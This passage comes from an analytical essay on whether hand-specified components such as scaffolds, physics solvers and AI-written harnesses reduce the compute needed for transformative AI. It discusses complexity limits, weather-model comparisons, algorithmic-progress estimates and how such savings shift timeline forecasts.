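Gai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why same-size students might fail. A simple example illustrates the problem of finding whether any route leads from one town to another on a map of one-way roads. The model only has to look up whether a road runs directly from one given town to another. The scaffold uses these answers to find the towns one road from the start, then the new towns one road from those, and so on until it finds no more. With 1,000 towns, this takes at most a million lookups.

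A student that answers in one pass has to do all of this inside the network. A transformer can do a lot of work in parallel, but its number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence, and that limit doesn't rise with the number of towns.

This alone doesn't prove that the network will fail, since there might be a shortcut. The argument against a shortcut comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Finding a route is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, which roughly contains the problems a computer with very little memory could solve if it always guessed correctly. If such a transformer could find routes on every map, every problem in NL would also be in TC⁰. The argument therefore assumes that some problems in NL are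 outside TC⁰, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

Writing a short note while reasoning doesn't get around the limit. A note of 20 yes-or-no symbols has only about a million possible versions, so a large enough network could in principle check them all at once without writing any. The proof therefore also covers students whose notes grow only with the logarithm of the map's size. It doesn't cover longer notes, which is consistent with the arithmetic experiment.

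The theorem concerns maps of unlimited size, so it doesn't determine how large a network needs to be for a given map. Adding layers can help a lot, because a network that has computed every route of up to four roads can join pairs of them to find every route of up to eight. About ten such doublings are enough for 1,000 towns, and 20 are enough for a million. Gai and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can solve the problem if its number of layers grows with the map. Replacing this search may therefore take only a moderately deeper network, although training might still fail to find the right method.

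### What the saving costs

Suppose a 4-billion-parameter model could match the 85-call scaffold on competition mathematics with one answer of ordinary length. The compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its parameter count times the number of tokens. If every call has the same length, the scaffold, which uses a 1.7-billion-parameter model, needs 85 × 1.7 / 4, or about 36 times as much compute per problem as the larger model. Training compute also depends on the amount of data. If data grow in proportion to model size, training the larger model takes (4/1.7)^2, or about 5.5 times as much compute as training the smaller one. Relative to the larger model, the scaffold then has a training factor of 0.18 and a running factor of 36.

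Those factors imply a break-even point. Suppose the smaller model trains on 2 trillion tokens, the larger one trains on 4.7 trillion, and each call produces 2,000 tokens. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token and running takes about two, so the scaffold saves about 9 × 10^22 FLOP in training but uses an extra 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP on each problem. The extra running compute cancels the saving after about 165 million problems.

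The comparison changes if the larger student has to write out the whole search, as the student models in Gai and colleagues' work did. With a four-call tree, it produces about as many tokens as the scaffold but uses more than twice as much compute per token. The scaffold then uses less compute both to train and to run, however many people use it.

Long searches also take time, and more processors can shorten only part of it. In the 85-call tree, all 64 first attempts can run at once, so the user waits for four rounds of calls. But the steps in a single line of reasoning have to run one after another. Brown pointed out on Latent Space that a model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks to test, and that researchers often need the result before they can choose the next experiment. He thought this was the strongest argument for expecting AI progress to take longer.

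## How much of the work can be specified, and at what cost?

Hand-written parts, such as search in games and rules in geometry, have so far saved the most compute on single components or in narrow subjects. A system that does most of an economy's mental work also needs abilities that nobody knows how to write down, and the compute needed to learn them limits the total saving.

### The part that stays learned

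Suppose a purely learned system spends a share p of its training compute on functions that people could specify instead, and specifying them makes them k times cheaper. If the rest costs the same as before, the hybrid factor is

(1 − p) + p/k.

With k = 1,000 and p = 0.5, the factor is 0.5005, so cutting the compute for half the work a thousandfold only roughly halves the total. With the same k and p = 0.99, the factor is about 0.011, so the total becomes about 91 times smaller. The formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program can run when extra processors speed up only part of it. The table shows how many times smaller the total becomes.

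| Share of compute specified | Specified part 10 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If people specify a fraction p of the work by hand, the total compute falls by at most a factor of 1/(1 − p), even if the specified part uses no compute. To cut Cotra's short-horizon median from 10^31 FLOP to 10^24 this way, they would have to specify all but a ten-millionth of the work. Byrnes's proposal avoids this limit because a better learning algorithm would also reduce the compute needed for the learned part.

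The savings depend on the share of compute that can be specified, which can be very different from the share of tasks. An insurance office could write down rules for checking dates, adding up amounts and applying policy limits, and these might be 80 percent of the steps in handling a claim. But a learned system would probably need most of its training to understand the claimant's letter and judge whether the story makes sense. If the rule-bound steps account for only 10 percent of the compute, specifying them perfectly saves only 10 percent. Research has a similar problem. Statistical software already exists, but nobody has a procedure for choosing a question worth studying. Measuring p in a trained network is also hard, because the same weights can contribute to many abilities.

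The formula assumes that specifying one part doesn't change how much compute the rest needs. If the compute for the learned part changes by a factor r, the hybrid factor becomes r(1 − p) + p/k. A written component can make the rest easier to learn, as AlphaGeometry's deduction engine did by producing theorems to train on. With p = 0.5, k = 1,000 and r = 0.1, the reduction in compute rises from about twofold to about twentyfold. A written component can also make the rest harder to train, and with r = 3 the hybrid needs about 50 percent more compute than the purely learned system. And k can be below one, because a written procedure may take more operations than a network that has learned a shortcut.

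### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting should suit hand specification well, because physicists know the equations for how air moves, warms and cools. A conventional forecasting model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves these equations in short time steps. Clouds and some other features are too small for the grid to represent, so the model uses approximations that researchers tune by hand.

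*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval et al., 2023) introduced Google's NeuralGCM, which keeps the equation solver and replaces those approximations with a neural network. The solver handles the large-scale movement of air, so the network only has to process one vertical column of the atmosphere at a time. One version produces an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts used to estimate uncertainty. It has only 11.5 million parameters, but its errors were lower than those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' ensemble for almost all variables and lead times.

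NeuralGCM also runs far faster than conventional models. In 24 hours, it simulates 70,000 days of weather on one of Google's TPU chips, while X-SHiELD, a very detailed physics-based model, simulates 19 days on 13,824 processor cores. Kochkov and colleagues attribute the savings to NeuralGCM's much coarser grid. This comparison shows how much computation a developer can save by adding learning to a written model. To estimate the hybrid factor, we would instead have to compare a hybrid with a model that learns everything.

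Fully learned models have needed less training for similar accuracy. *U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) compares several ensembles, and *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) compiles the compute used to train them. The errors in the table are for geopotential, a measure of height, at a pressure level about 5.5 kilometres up, where it shows the large-scale weather pattern.

| Model | Design | Training | Error at 1 day | 3 days | 10 days |
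|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre's ensemble | Physics | – | 22.4 | 58.3 | 262 |
| NeuralGCM | Hybrid | 1,280 TPU v5e-days | 22.9 | 54.6 | 254 |
| GenCast | Learned | 160 TPU v5-days | 20.2 | 54.3 | 254 |
| U-Cast, four networks | Learned | 11.8 H200-days | 19.6 | 53.5 | 253 |

GenCast, which dates from about the same time as NeuralGCM, used a much finer grid and took an eighth as many chip-days to train, although on different chips. Choi and Hong (2026) then matched GenCast's average accuracy with about a tenth of its training compute (*Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*).

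Cheon's own model, Sonny-ENS, took 2.7 days to train on a single A40, an older graphics chip. Its average error was 2.4 percent lower than NeuralGCM's, and it did better on 79 percent of the 76 measures available for both. NeuralGCM used about 470 times as many chip-days, a gap too large for differences between the chips to explain. Three years of better training methods probably explain a good part of it. If those methods improved threefold a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten reported for AI in general, they would account for a factor of 27 and leave a factor of about 18. More compute still helps. FGN, a learned model that took 490 TPU-days to train, had 6.3 percent lower error than Sonny-ENS.

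The solver is one likely reason why knowing the equations didn't reduce the compute needed for training. At the resolution of NeuralGCM's ensemble, it advances six minutes at a time, since longer steps would make the calculation unstable. Cheon's network advances 12 hours in one step, a span that takes the solver 120 steps. To train NeuralGCM, the developers also had to pass corrections back through hundreds of these solver steps. The solver takes five steps for each run of NeuralGCM's network, and each run uses about as much compute as 1.5 steps, so the hand-written solver uses roughly three quarters of the compute needed to run the model (5/6.5).

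Most of Cheon's accuracy came from general choices about training and size. Replacing the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights, with a more common one raised the error of a small version by 3.3 percent, while simplifying the hand-designed treatment of the globe near the poles raised it by only 0.1 percent. The network also learned where small errors grow fastest, which forecasters had previously built in. The European Centre adds disturbances where physical theory predicts this growth. Cheon's training did not specify these places, but differences between the network's forecasts grew in nearly the same ones, with a correlation of 0.91.

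The equations may help more over longer periods. NeuralGCM was trained on forecasts of a few days, yet when Kochkov and colleagues supplied historical sea temperatures, some versions reproduced 40 years of global warming. The learned models in the table forecast at most 15 days ahead, so the compute used to train them is a poor guide to what this harder task would need. Even with the physics, 15 of NeuralGCM's 37 forty-year runs became unstable, and its response to a sea four degrees warmer departed from what climate scientists expect. Physics-based models don't always do better in unfamiliar weather either. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that AI ensembles did better than conventional ones on record-breaking heat.

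The learned models still depend on the equations through their training data. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of these models learn from "analyses", which are estimates of past weather that a physics-based model produces from observations. The WeatherNext 3 model also learns directly from satellite and weather station data, but still starts each forecast partly from an analysis. NeuralGCM trained on the same kind of data as the learned models, so comparing it with them is fair in this respect. But the figures for training compute leave out the compute used to produce the analyses.

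### What experts leave out

Weather forecasters know which equations to use. In most other work, experts have to guess what matters, and Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, used a simple simulation to show what happens when they guess slightly wrong. The task was to predict a number from 1,000 variables, of which only ten mattered. They compared four statistical models:

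- An "oracle" used exactly the right ten variables.
- An "expert" used nine of the right variables and one irrelevant one.
- A flexible model used all 1,000.
- A regularised model also started with all 1,000, but a penalty pushed the weights of unhelpful variables to zero.

The flexible model needed 1,500 observations to predict as well as the oracle did with 15. The number of operations in the standard calculation is roughly the number of observations times the square of the number of variables, which gives 1,500 for the oracle and 1.5 billion for the flexible model. Knowing the right variables therefore reduced the data needed by a factor of 100 and the compute by a factor of about a million.

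The expert model also learned quickly, but then it stopped improving, and the flexible models eventually overtook it. If the ten variables are independent and equally important, leaving one out leaves a tenth of the variation unexplained, however much data the model gets.

Regularisation reduced the number of observations needed from 1,500 to 175, but it saved much less compute because it still involved all 1,000 variables. A hybrid could keep the expert's nine correct variables and search the others for any the expert missed. This would remove the limit on its accuracy, but it would also use much of the compute that the expert had saved, since that saving comes partly from not checking whether the expert was right.

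Thompson and colleagues offer this as an analogy for deep learning, in which a network has far more adjustable weights than it needs. The analogy is limited because nobody can give a developer a list of 1,000 variables that is sure to contain everything relevant to running a company. But it suggests one reason for the pattern Sutton described. The expert's knowledge helps most when there is little data, and the error from the missing variable becomes noticeable only once the other errors are small.

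### The cost of writing it down

Atmospheric models also indicate how much human work specification can take. Kochkov and colleagues counted 376,578 lines of code in FV3, a physics-based atmospheric model from the US weather agency NOAA, and 5,417 in GraphCast, a fully learned model. Researchers have been improving physics-based models for about 70 years and still tune them by hand to historical data.

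If a programmer finishes ten lines a day, including design and testing, and works 220 days a year, FV3 would take about 170 person-years to write, or $34 million at $200,000 per person-year. A developer planning a billion-dollar training run would pay that to halve the cost of the run, so wages are unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large developer. However, the estimate excludes the scientific work, and funding that work would not guarantee that people find equally good rules for management or research.

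The software around AI agents can be long too. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied roughly four million lines of source code from eleven agents, most of them for programming, and one system that coordinates other agents. Yet mini-SWE-agent, which did about as well as Claude Code in Liu and Han's tests, has about 100 lines. Much of the extra code handles safety, recovery from errors, costs and add-ons. A company may need all of that before it can use an agent, but the code does little to reduce the training the model needs.

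Building specialised scaffolds takes more knowledge of the work. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from OpenAI and Anthropic. One team wrote its own code checkers and connected its agent to logs and a web browser. Another spent several rounds adjusting how one model graded another's designs. Someone has to repeat much of this work for each new field.

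Written software also needs maintenance. When Barbaste and colleagues repeated their study after three months, they had to substantially revise three of their earlier observations because the agents had changed so much. Rules that depend on outside details break especially easily. A script written to click a button labelled "Submit" may fail when the website changes the label to "Send", even though a person would hardly notice.

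### When AI writes the code

If AI can write and repair these programs, specifying many more tasks could become practical. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, using scaffolds that started with access to a model and some tools but no strategy for using them.

The agent works through 200 training tasks, and the system collects a small batch of failures and records which functions ran during each. A stronger model then rewrites the functions involved, changing or adding at most ten at a time. The new program has to solve some of the failed tasks. At intervals, the system checks it on 50 separate tasks and undoes the recent changes if the success rate has fallen. The stronger model is instructed to put predictable steps into code and leave judgements about meaning to the agent's own model.

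Li and colleagues tested the finished scaffolds on 50 new tasks from each of two benchmarks. The BrowseComp-Plus tasks are difficult questions about a fixed collection of documents, and the WebArena-Verified tasks involve a shopping site, a forum and a map. For comparison, they ran each model in an ordinary loop, in which it chooses one tool at a time.

| Model | BrowseComp-Plus, ordinary loop | BrowseComp-Plus, AI-written scaffold | WebArena, ordinary loop | WebArena, AI-written scaffold |
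|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.0% | 49.3% | 30.0% | 45.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.0% | 39.3% | 12.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.0% | 29.3% | 6.7% | 45.3% |

With so few tasks, most of these scores are uncertain by around ten points, so the differences for the two larger models on BrowseComp-Plus could be due to chance. The gains for the smaller models on WebArena are much clearer. The scaffolds also transferred between models. The system developed the WebArena scaffold with gpt-oss-120b, and it worked just as well with Qwen3.5-4B, which has about a thirtieth as many parameters.

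This doesn't mean the scaffold reduces training compute thirtyfold, because the larger model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, so the two models differ much less in compute than in size. The models also matched only on tasks from three websites. The WebArena scaffold has separate routines for each site, which would help little on an unfamiliar one. The human-designed scaffold that Qian and colleagues tested also evened out two models' scores.

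For these repetitive tasks, a large share of the running compute could be specified. On WebArena, gpt-oss-120b needed 3.8 calls per task with the scaffold, compared with 26.3 in the ordinary loop. The cost fell 27-fold, more than the number of calls did, because the model no longer had to reread a long history at each call. Insurance claims or routine bookkeeping might allow similar savings if the cases are alike and somebody can check the results. An automatic writer needs that check because it learns what to fix from failed attempts, but much research and management work has no quick test of success.

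Li and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time, on BrowseComp-Plus with gpt-oss-20b. The full method solved 36 percent of the test tasks after ten rounds of changes. It solved 18 percent without the function records and the limits on what the writer could change, 22 percent without the check on separate tasks, and 28 percent when the writer saw one failure at a time. They ran each version only once, so the last difference, of four tasks, may be chance. The effect of removing the check is clearer. Success on the separate tasks rose to 30 percent, then fell to 16 percent as new repairs broke things that had worked. AI-written rules can therefore be brittle too, although an automatic test can catch some of the damage.

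Barbaste and colleagues describe a similar system by Lin and colleagues, called Agentic Harness Engineering. It started with a scaffold that offered only a command line, and its final version solved 71.9 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, though that score alone doesn't show how much the scaffold added. The final scaffold also transferred to other families of models. The improvement came from tools, long-term memory and the code that runs between model calls, while changing the main instructions alone didn't help.

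Seong and colleagues propose going a step further, with one AI system that improves scaffolds and another that improves the first system's methods. They give no results, so the paper is not evidence that this plan for removing human labour would work.

### Should the writer's compute count?

Li and colleagues' cost figures leave out the cost of the model that wrote the scaffold. With gpt-oss-120b, the WebArena scaffold saved $2.62 on 50 tasks, or about five cents per task. If writing the scaffold cost $500, it would pay for itself after roughly 9,500 tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is worthwhile only if people reuse the scaffold often enough.

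Writing the scaffold would take very little compute compared with training a large model. If the writer processes 100 million tokens at 2 × 10^11 FLOP each, the total is 2 × 10^19 FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP training run. Running the trial tasks would add to this, as would repeating the process for thousands of occupations, but writing 10,000 such scaffolds would still take only 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

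The compute used to train the writer is much larger. Suppose training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4's, and the writer helps build a hybrid that needs 10^24 FLOP to do a job for which a purely learned system would need 10^26. The hybrid factor is 0.01 excluding the writer's training and about 5 including it. If the hybrid needs 10^28 FLOP and the purely learned system would need 10^30, including the writer's training only raises the factor from 0.01 to 0.0105.

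A company that can already rent the writer has no reason to count all the compute used to train it. But a forecaster estimating when anyone could first build the hybrid has to check that a capable enough writer would exist by then. If the writer itself has to be nearly transformative, most of the compute is needed before the hybrid can save any.

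## What a compute saving is worth in years

A compute saving brings a forecast forward by as long as ordinary growth would have taken to supply the same gain. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, a project can afford g^t times as much after t years. A hybrid with factor f needs 1/f times less than a learned system, so setting g^t equal to 1/f gives

t = ln(1/f) / ln(g).

A hundredfold saving in compute is worth ln(100)/ln(3.6), or 3.6 years, at the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra expected, and ln(100)/ln(10.7), or 1.9 years, at the 10.7-fold annual growth that followed.

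| Hybrid factor | Change in date at 3.6-fold growth | Change in date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.4 years earlier | 2.9 years earlier |
| 0.01 | 3.6 years earlier | 1.9 years earlier |
| 0.1 | 1.8 years earlier | 1.0 year earlier |
| 0.5 | 6 months earlier | 4 months earlier |
| 3 | 10 months later | 6 months later |
| 10 | 1.8 years later | 1.0 year later |

A design that halves the cost of a billion-dollar training run saves $500 million, but at 10.7-fold annual growth it brings the date forward by less than four months, because the time saved depends on the logarithm of the reduction in compute.

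The last two rows give dates for the hybrid itself. Those dates don't delay the overall forecast, because the learned route would still be available and the forecast depends on whichever route succeeds first.

### When the factor is uncertain

An error of one order of magnitude in f shifts the hybrid's date by 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, or by about one year at 10.7-fold growth. In the earlier example, the learned system needs 10^30 FLOP, give or take two orders of magnitude, and the hybrid factor f is one tenth, give or take one order of magnitude. At 10.7-fold growth, the learned system's date is uncertain by 1.9 years either way, while the hybrid's date is one year earlier and uncertain by 2.2 years. At 3.6-fold growth, the learned system's date is uncertain by 3.6 years and the hybrid's by 4.0.

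Uncertainty about f can also bring the forecast forward, even when the central value of f is one and the typical hybrid saves no compute. Suppose f is equally likely to be 0.01 or 100, and that the software will be ready in time. The hybrid is then equally likely to arrive 1.9 years before or after the learned system. But if the hybrid needs more compute, developers can build the learned system instead, so the first transformative system arrives 1.9 years early half the time and on schedule the other half. On average, the forecast moves forward by about a year.

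The growth rate is uncertain too. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for variables such as the rate of algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, from 231 language models, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, effective compute grows between 6- and 23-fold a year, and a hundredfold saving is worth 2.5 years at the slower rate or 1.5 years at the faster one.

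### What the trend already includes

Measured algorithmic progress includes many human design choices, such as new network layouts, better training rules and the selection of web pages to train on. A forecaster who extends the trend has already assumed that people will keep making improvements like these, so only savings beyond the trend can make the forecast date any earlier.

Forecasters should compare a hybrid with the best learned system of the same date. Suppose that in 2031 somebody builds a hybrid that needs a thousandth of the compute of a 2026 learned system. If ordinary algorithms improve threefold a year, a learned system in 2031 will need about 240 times less compute than one in 2026, so the hybrid beats it by a factor of only about four. At 10.7-fold annual growth, that saving is worth seven months. Comparing the hybrid with the 2026 system would give 2.9 years instead.

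The saving a forecaster can add for hand-designed parts also depends on how they measured growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of effective compute from pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns to predict text, at more than tenfold a year. It also cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after pretraining, which can include scaffolds and tools, are worth a further threefold a year. A forecaster who multiplies the two rates gets growth of about 30-fold a year, but can't then apply a separate discount for an ordinary scaffold, because that would count the same saving twice.

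Leaving out the later improvements would miss much of the progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models with downloadable weights whose base versions predicted text equally well. Their scores on a general index of ability still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best such models (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). About half the progress therefore came from something other than better prediction, mainly further training and more computation during use. Ivanov is unsure whether the result also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

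### Where algorithmic progress comes from

A growth rate is safer to extend if we know what produced it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimate that algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took small transformers, undid well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the one from switching to transformers, multiply to 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older kind of network.

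Much of the rest depended on scale. Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at reaching a high error, which takes little compute, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. At the compute budgets of 2017, it was about 77 times as efficient, based on the fitted curves. The advantage would have grown as developers bought more compute, even if nobody had invented anything else.

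Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves and added estimates from other work to account for a 3,360-fold gain. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and better balancing model size against the amount of training data contributed another 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gain in logarithmic terms, and both depend on scale. The result relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

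This creates another way to count a gain twice. An estimate of how much compute a transformer would need to become transformative already includes the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, so the growth rate should include only improvements on the transformer. Dividing 3,360 by 352 leaves a gain of about 9.5 times. Spread evenly from 2017 to 2023, that is about 45 percent a year, much closer to the 30 percent that Cotra assumed than to a threefold gain each year. But Gundlach and colleagues left better training data out of the total because they considered the published estimates too uncertain.

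Better data may account for most of the progress in pretraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, switching to the newer data helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching to the newer recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were nearly independent, so together they were equivalent to about 44 times the compute, or a factor of 1.9 a year. The recipes alone improved by about 24 percent a year.

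Preparing training data already involves a lot of human judgement. The 2019 collection contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections came from much wider searches of the web and were filtered with more sophisticated methods, some of which were themselves trained models. A hybrid whose main advantage is that people choose its training data carefully may therefore add little to the trend.

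Patel and Han warn that careful selection probably matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost anything useful. They also think their test understates the value of the newer recipes, whose main benefit was often to make very large training runs possible by keeping them stable. Without that stability, extra compute might have been useless.

Both studies imply that algorithmic progress could slow if budgets stopped growing. Hand design would save the most time in that case. If physical compute stayed constant and methods improved by a factor of only 1.9 a year, a hundredfold saving would be worth 7.3 years, almost four times as much as at 10.7-fold annual growth.

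Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale only slightly inflates companies' own measurements of efficiency gains. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company could test the new methods at the 2025 budget. If the old methods then need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match them, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient. The correction is small because the budget only tripled between the two models, whereas a comparison with the LSTMs of 2012 covers many orders of magnitude of compute. But Davidson is guessing how companies calculate these gains, and he asks them to publish the data.

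### When the design arrives too late

These conversions assume somebody finishes designing the hybrid in time. Suppose a learned system becomes affordable in January 2032, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and a hybrid would need a hundredth of the compute. Enough hardware for the hybrid exists by early 2030, but people don't finish designing it until January 2035. The first transformative system still arrives in 2032, so the saving doesn't change the forecast.

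If people had finished the design in January 2031, the compute saving would have gained one year. To gain the full 1.9 years, they would have had to finish the design by early 2030. The gain is therefore either the years that the compute saving is worth or the years between the completed design and the learned system, whichever is smaller.

The late hybrid could still matter after 2032, because more organisations could afford to build one, but its advantage may have shrunk by then. If the hundredfold saving is relative to the learned system of 2032, and the compute that learned systems need keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the hybrid of 2035 needs about a quarter of the compute of a learned system built that year.

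Byrnes's proposal is the extreme case, because developers already have enough hardware for it. Reducing his estimate from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would not make transformative AI arrive sooner, except perhaps by making experiments cheaper.

### Growth rates in late 2026

The 10.7-fold rate may already be too low. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence in October 2026 and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

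If effective compute grows twice as fast, ln(g) doubles and every saving is worth half as many years. A hundredfold saving is then worth one year instead of 1.9, and a tenfold saving six months. Over METR's range, the hundredfold saving is worth between eight months and 1.5 years. These figures assume that the whole industry speeds up as Anthropic did, and that METR's measure of progress rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute.

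OpenAI's figures show a sharper change. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity for successive models. The logarithm fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

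Converting that to growth in effective compute requires a scaling exponent, which OpenAI has not published. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, the older slope implies growth of about 1.6-fold a year and the newer one about 50-fold. A hundredfold saving would be worth nine years at the older rate and 14 months at the newer one. With an exponent of 0.1, the newer rate would be only about sevenfold a year, so the data show an acceleration much more clearly than the value of g.

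The slow years before 2026 also make the change look larger. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity leaves out this kind of progress because it describes a model before reinforcement learning begins.

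Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither METR's nor Epoch AI's index of general ability sped up at the same time. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so ability can rise while perplexity hardly changes. The sevenfold figure is therefore a poor choice for g.

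Some of the acceleration may be temporary. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and unused compute all at once. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. If these explanations are right, growth could slow again once the companies have caught up, and a compute saving would again be worth more years.

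### Could AI find a hybrid sooner?

METR guessed that about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI helping with research. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments.

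Faster research doesn't necessarily help hybrids overtake learned systems. Suppose the learned system is four years away at the old pace, and a hybrid that needs a hundredth of the compute is five years of design work away. If AI makes everything 1.7 times as fast, the learned system arrives in 2.4 years and the hybrid design in 2.9, so the hybrid is still too late. If AI makes hybrid design three times as fast and everything else 1.7 times as fast, the design is ready in 1.7 years. There is enough hardware for it by then, so the forecast becomes another eight months earlier.

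AI might speed up hybrid design that much where a program can test each idea with little compute. Li and colleagues' system already writes useful scaffolds by trying changes on sample tasks and undoing those that fail. But ordinary methods can benefit from the same approach, so AI may speed up both. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much past work on training data consisted of experiments that automated researchers could run.

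A new learning algorithm is harder to test. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With ten times the research labour and the same compute, progress is only 3.5 times as fast, because the extra researchers have to share the machines. Small experiments can also mislead if a design's advantage depends on scale. Davidson gives the hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by 10 percent at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. An AI researcher limited to small runs could easily discard it, or keep a hand-built feature whose benefit disappears in a large model.

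Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Such a burst could include a new kind of learner, and it would bring forward the date of transformative AI whether or not anyone called the result a hybrid. But a forecaster who had already raised g to allow for the burst would be counting it twice if they also included it in f.

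### Early and late forecasts

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now think an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median arrival date was February 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

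If that forecast is right, hybrids have very little time to affect when transformative AI arrives. At 1.7 times the old pace, a hundredfold compute saving would bring the date forward by 1.1 years, and a design finished in 2028 would probably be too late to change it at all. The scaffolds that developers already use are more likely to make a difference than a brain-like algorithm that nobody has written.

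In August, the same group's forecasts were later and much more spread out. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast an easier milestone, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10 percent chance of a date after October 2070. Halstead's median was January 2029, with a 10 percent chance of a date after January 2050. A two-year change from hand design is small compared with that uncertainty. The speed of the revision is also a reason for caution, since the acceleration they inferred in November had less than a 4 percent chance under even the most aggressive version of their August model.

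Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa described an eight-parameter model in METR's *Notes* that forecast 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032. The same month, Astral Codex Ten described the range of serious opinion as the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates mostly from people who expect present methods to fail. Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years, counted from 2025, gives 2030 to 2050.

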